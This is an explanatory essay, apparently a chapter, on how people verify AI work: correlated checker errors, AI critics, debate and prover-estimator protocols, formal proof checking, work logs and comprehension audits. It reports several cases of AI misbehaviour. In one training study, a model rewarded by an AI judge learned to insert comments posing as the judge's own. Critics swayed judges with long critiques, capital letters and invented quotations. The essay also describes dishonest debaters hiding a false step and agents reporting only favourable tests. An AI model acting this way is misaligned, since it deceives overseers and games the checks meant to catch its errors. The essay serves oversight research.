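Suppose two checkers are each wrong 10 percent of the time. They are both wrong 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their errors are identical. Checkers with identical errors also never disagree, so nothing prompts anyone to look further.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the checkers are both wrong with probability

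p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each have an error rate of 10 percent, the probability that both err on the same claim is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent, nearly four times the 1 percent for independent checkers.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

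Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Better models can therefore make fewer shared errors and still be worse at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose two checkers' error rates each fall from 20 to 5 percent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. By the formula, the share of items they both get wrong falls from 7.2 to 3.1 percent, but the share of the first checker's errors that the second misses rises from 36 to 62 percent.

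Kim and colleagues also studied models grading other models. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company.

### Does a different model family help?

An obvious remedy is to use a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They trained two kinds of simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate true claims from false ones, then counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim.

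With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when the models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two checkers with error rates of 10 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Lowering both error rates to 8 percent without changing the correlation has the same effect. Shared errors also varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the shared errors of a particular pair rather than assuming that different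 families are independent.

That usually requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the problem without them, by giving both models a claim and its opposite:

- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

If both models accept both claims, anyone can tell that they share an error without doing the arithmetic. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look like a correct verdict. In the researchers' example, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs and also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. The check reveals those six errors but misses the other four.

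In the experiments, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written verdicts, depending on the set of questions. The check reveals less when a model is more consistent, even if the model is wrong just as often, so internal checks have the same weakness when applied to the checkers themselves.

Agreement between models is still some evidence that a claim is true. On three of the four sets of questions, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Picking at random would have been wrong half the time, because each pair of claims contained one true and one false statement. These were separate short claims that neither model had written, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may overlap more when one model checks text the other wrote.

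### Counting independent votes

Larger panels have the same problem. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use a formula that converts N models with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In Gorbett and colleagues' data, seven models had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.285, or about 3.5. They cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

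Voting can even make the result worse. The best of Nee and colleagues' seven models answered 95.3 percent of the questions correctly, but a simple vote among all seven was right only 88.6 percent of the time, with ties counted as errors. At least one model had the right answer to 99.8 percent of the questions, so nearly all of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised accuracy to 96.2 percent.

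### AI critics and planted errors

An AI checker can write a critique that points out specific errors for a person to confirm, instead of giving only a verdict. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write such critiques of computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program and could run the code. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

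CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer fabricated ones. A programmer can often expose a fabricated bug by running the code.

An inserted bug is an isolated error because it conflicts with what the program is supposed to do. The contractors had to hide the bug, but they did not have to surround it with false statements that supported it. They made the bugs hard to find by checking that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The results may therefore understate how well critics find ordinary slips, and they provide little evidence about how well critics find coherent fabrications.

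McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, and contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of these cases. But the sample included only errors that an earlier reviewer had noticed, so it excluded any that were convincing enough to fool that reviewer. More encouragingly, the critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier reviewers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding. The researchers did not sort these errors by whether they were backed by false support.

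A critic can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on oversight records only whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the mistake. Their five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions in which experts have either confirmed the reasoning or marked where it fails. Some of the flawed solutions were hard cases the researchers selected. For others, they asked a model to introduce a flaw, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the result.

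The flaws are serious enough to make the final answer wrong. An early mistake in a long solution can carry through to the end, with every later step following correctly from it. This is closer to a coherent fabrication than a single inserted bug is. But the critic can check each step against the original question, whereas a council clerk has nothing comparable to check an invented study against.

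When Recchia and colleagues tested leading models in 2025, human experts still beat the best of them on some tasks. Newer models can check much more, but tests of them also often rely on planted errors. For example, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on court citations using real briefs with false citations added.

Of the tests described here, Yin and colleagues' comes closest to measuring mutually supporting falsehoods. Their judges, who could not search for sources, did much worse when a false claim had an invented source than when it merely sounded certain. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had access to search and found every nonexistent case they had planted. A critic's score on planted errors therefore probably overstates how well it would catch coherent fabrications if it sees only the text, and overstates this much less if it can look things up. To test this directly, researchers could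 add invented studies with supporting details to an error-finding dataset and mark which false statements depend on which.

### When agents pass falsehoods on

Developers increasingly have several AI agents work on one task and read each other's output. One agent might invent the Halvorsen and Pryce study, a second might put its figures in a table, and a third might repeat them in the summary. A reviewer might think the three agents had reached the same claim independently, although the second and third took it from the first.

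Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied how false claims spread among six agents that answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, an agent could see what the agents connected to it had written in the round before. Jamshidi describes the spread with the *effective reproduction number*, a measure from epidemiology. False claims keep spreading when this number is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

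Without any defence, the number was 1.08. It was 1.21 when a few agents had many connections and most had few, because a well-connected agent can pass a false claim to many others at once.

Jamshidi's mathematical model assumes, rather than shows, that an agent is more likely to adopt a claim that another agent states confidently and less likely to adopt one that conflicts with its own output. Under these assumptions, a false claim that fits what the agents have already written would spread more easily.

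The proposed defence checks claims against external evidence, gives less weight to unreliable agents, limits how much agents influence one another and isolates the worst of them. With all four measures in place, the reproduction number fell from 1.08 to 0.81, and the share of false claims fell from 11.8 to 7.2 percent. In the networks with a few well-connected agents, the reproduction number fell from 1.21 to 0.92. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the external checks alone.

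## Debate, cross-examination and audits of the work process

An AI critic reading the council's report has no particular reason to single out the Halvorsen and Pryce study. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to give it a reason. One AI system gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Training both systems to win rewards the second for finding the weakest part of the first one's argument.

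### How a debate narrows a dispute

In a debate, the judge does not have to read all the work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that has written a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then objects to a single step, which relies on a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A human judge can settle this by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

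Twenty rounds are enough to narrow an argument of about a million steps to a single step if the critic picks the faulty half each time. In the council's report, a critic that knew the literature could identify the invented study directly, and a councillor could confirm the objection with one search. Avianca's lawyers did much the same for the court when they listed the cases they could not find.

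The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power can get right answers by judging such a debate, even on problems far too large to work through alone. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic always knows which half to pick.

### One false step that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests from around 2020 in which people played the debaters and the judge. The tests revealed the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false.

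In a simplified version of one of their examples, two debaters disagree about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the right answer. The dishonest debater still says it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor.

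The honest debater knows that exactly one of those ten claims is false but cannot tell which, because no known method finds the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. So the honest debater guesses, and the dishonest one divides the chosen range into ten again. If the judge can check a range after three rounds, there are 1,000 possible ranges, and guessing leads to the false claim in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge checks a true claim and has no reason to reject the argument.

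An honest argument and a dishonest one look nearly the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be hard. They worried more about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater picks a substantial claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, assumes it, and repeats. A judge cannot identify these arguments by their length, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments that the researchers had written out less than halfway already had around 30 steps each.

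Spot checks fail on obfuscated arguments for a different reason than they fail on coherent fabrications. Nearly every statement in an obfuscated argument is true, so the false one is hard to find. In the prime number example, even a judge who recognised the false claim on sight would have to examine 950 of the 1,000 ranges for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano did find a remedy for another trick, in which a debater says something vague and later chooses whichever meaning is convenient. Under their *cross-examination* rule, the system saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since.

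Suppose the council's AI says that attendance rose by 3.1 points, and a critic objects that the weakest attenders may have left the schools. The AI replies that the figure covers only pupils who stayed. The critic then asks the saved copy which pupils the figure covers. If the copy answers that the figure covers everyone enrolled, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing anything about school attendance. To avoid such contradictions, a dishonest debater has to decide every detail in advance, which gives the critic something definite to attack.

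Questioning a saved copy of the debater is a weaker test of an invented study than asking about it in a fresh session, because the saved copy can still read the number of pupils off page 3. Cross-examination catches a debater that changes its story, but not one that sticks to a false story. It does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem either, because the debater in the prime number example never needs to change its story.

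### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task. In their protocol, a *prover* divides a claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks one of these claims and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. A person judges the claim reached in the last round. The prover's score rises by the size of the estimator's error if the label was right and falls by the same amount if it was wrong.

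In the prime number example, the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so it gives each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover does not know where the factor is either. If it picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So the prover gains nothing from a flaw that it cannot find itself.

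The guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on *stability*, which means that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors are distributed. An argument is more stable when ρ is lower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies favour the drug, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because each error could fall on a different step.

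An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which it divides the problem. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The prover must also know the answers to its own smaller claims. When these conditions fail, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments on average, but the protocol may also reject true ones. This is a real drawback because many sound arguments need every step to hold.

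The amount of work the estimator must do also limits the guarantee. The bound on that work includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each round divides the problem into very few parts.

Checking the theory has also taken time. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first full version of the protocol with trained language models. They present it as a case of misaligned incentives, although they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

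### Trials with human judges

Most experiments have tested simpler debates, in which two models exchange a few short speeches about a question with two possible answers. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A reader of the council's report is in much the same position as someone with a single adviser.

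Two experiments from 2024 shaped the later work. Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues also tested debates without a hidden text, and these did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when judges had a single adviser instead of a debate, they agreed more with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

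Two later studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known developments in science and technology. They recruited 507 people for five experiments, selecting them so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

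| Experiment | What judges read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Carro and colleagues' experiment is especially relevant to coherent fabrication because each debater, played by Claude Opus 4.5, had to keep its arguments consistent with a general position. For example, a debater who claimed that US policy in the 1970s had only encouraged research into supersonic aircraft also had to maintain that such aircraft had never existed. The false side therefore defended a connected false account, and hearing from an opponent helped people reject it.

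The debate did not help the judges very much. They gave 38 right answers out of 92 (41 percent) before it and 53 (58 percent) after it. With two possible answers, guessing would give 46, so the final score is not clearly better than chance. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, and letting them discuss the question first did not improve it further.

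### Trials with AI judges

People cannot judge millions of debates during training, so developers would need AI judges for most of them. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the other models that were not given a prior belief showed no significant change.

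A judge may simply be deferring to a better-informed critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critics that could either agree with a proposed solution or attack it. In five of eight combinations of models and tasks, debate made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mainly by helping it reject wrong ones. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge was capable enough to check the critic's points.

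Judges' performance fell sharply when the critic was mistaken. On one measure, a Qwen judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that gap may be due to critics making mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's verdict. Further rounds of rebuttal helped little. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may also have shared errors that neither could expose.

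### What happens when models train to win

These trials used existing models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In the other, it also read a critique by a second copy of the model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure how often it was wrong.

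Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising even after the solutions began to get worse. The model learned to declare problems flawed, to write in an authoritative tone, and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. This is better evidence than Wen and colleagues' flawed experiment that training for approval can produce convincing wrong answers, although the approval here came from an AI judge rather than people.

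With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The steadiness is more useful than the higher peak because, when nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. With no length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers capped them at between 50 and 150 words. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that the critic still used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. They accept this up to a point, because developers would keep only the first model's solution and discard the critique.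 But a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

Debate training also took longer to reach its best result. Mathematics is a favourable subject for it, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on questions with no definite answer.

### Quotations that a program can check

In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed, although a text search would have exposed every fake quotation.

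Debate rules can include such a search. A program compares each quotation with the source and marks the ones that match word for word. A judge who cannot read a long document then sees passages from the document itself as well as each side's description of it. Without this external check, the debate would be a contest of plausibility. The check would stop a debater from quoting the Halvorsen and Pryce study, because the program would have no source to search.

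Checking a quotation against its source confirms only that the source contains those words. A quotation can match page 7 of the council's report even if the report is false and no pupils took part. A quotation from a genuine study may also fail to support the claim, but in a debate the opponent can at least quote the next sentence to supply missing context.

### Proofs that fail in many places

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted only if random checks would reveal a flaw in it, either because the argument is short enough or because a false one would fail in many places. Mathematicians can sometimes write proofs in a form where any false proof has errors in many places.

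Suppose a clerk wants to know whether two lists of 1,000 numbers are identical, and they differ in one entry. Comparing a single random entry finds the difference one time in 1,000. Instead, the clerk can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial,

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉₉₉x⁹⁹⁹,

and compare the two polynomials' values at a random x. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by the prime 1,000,003, which is larger than any number on the lists. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 of the 1,000,003 possible values of x. One random comparison therefore exposes the difference at least 99.9 percent of the time. The single wrong entry has changed the result almost everywhere.

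A *probabilistically checkable proof* does something similar for a whole mathematical proof. The author rewrites the proof in a longer, highly redundant form. A checker then reads a small, fixed number of symbols at random places, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, any supposed proof fails each check with a probability of at least one half, so ten independent checks all miss the problem less than once in 1,000 times.

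Ordinary prose has no such form, so a wrong date on page 3 of the council's report does not force an error on every other page, and an invented study may affect only the passages that mention it. The method also requires exact rules for what follows from what, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a study supports a recommendation. Even if the council's whole argument could be written in symbols, the proof would show only that the conclusion follows from the attendance figures, not that anyone had collected them.

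### Checking every step

A computer can also check a formal proof in full. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

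The program checks only whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from what the proof has already established, so coherence does not help a false proof pass. Even if false claims support one another, the proof would still have to derive them from the axioms somewhere, and the check would fail there.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

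1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had done this and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others written in different programming languages.

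The variety in the last step guards against correlated errors. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found many bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year, with help from AI models that had become very good at finding them. Breitner had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

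The first step still needs people. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A valid proof can also establish less than the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of 290 results, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the code had passed might trust the wrong claim, just as a reader might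 trust a claim because its cited source is real, even though the source does not support it.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was relatively easy to check because Mathlib already contained it. The statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the post appeared, its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

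### The code and logs behind a report

Most AI work includes claims about the world, which no proof checker can verify. But a reviewer can examine the code, data and logs behind it as well as the finished text.

Suppose an AI agent compares twenty ways of scheduling lessons, none of which makes any difference, and tests each at the usual 5 percent significance level. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the agent reports only that one, the text, table and summary will agree, and every number will come from a real calculation. A log listing all twenty tests will reveal the problem, but checking the report for consistency or looking up its references will not.

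Logs can also expose plain fabrication. If the report describes a test the agent never ran, the log has no entry for it. The code may show that the agent filled in missing attendance figures with the values it expected, even if the report doesn't mention it.

How much a log of the agent's work proves depends on how it was produced. If the agent wrote a summary of its own work, that summary is part of its output and can repeat the report's fabrications. If the computer recorded each command automatically and the agent could not edit the record, the log comes much closer to an external check. Even then, it may be incomplete or accurately record a test that measured the wrong thing. Running the code again on the original data provides stronger evidence, but it takes about as much computing time as the first run and cannot show whether the data are genuine.

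Reading logs is also slow, so the reviewer is soon back to sampling or to asking another model.

### Asking people to explain the work

An auditor can instead question the people who accepted the AI's work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for AI companies, whose own models already write most of their new code. They argue that the volume of output may overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

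In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study its code, results and history before telling the people responsible, who then have little time to prepare. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached its conclusions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For each important aspect, at least one of them has to show enough understanding. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can.

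The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. If the work fails, the company must pause any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors can examine only a sample, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. They use the same formula as the plant inspectors and assume that failures are independent.

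| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a rare one. To find rarer failures, the auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that drew few reviewer comments.

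This is a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that makes further work depend on such a test. The test would also be expensive, because auditors would need expert knowledge, access to confidential code, and enough time inside the company to learn how it works.

The method is useful against coherent fabrications in one respect. Someone who accepted the council's report without checking it could recite the 1,240 pupils and the gain of 3.1 points, but would struggle to say how the researchers chose the schools or where the original data were. The auditors would still have to check the answers, because a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still be wrong about whether the agent ran it.
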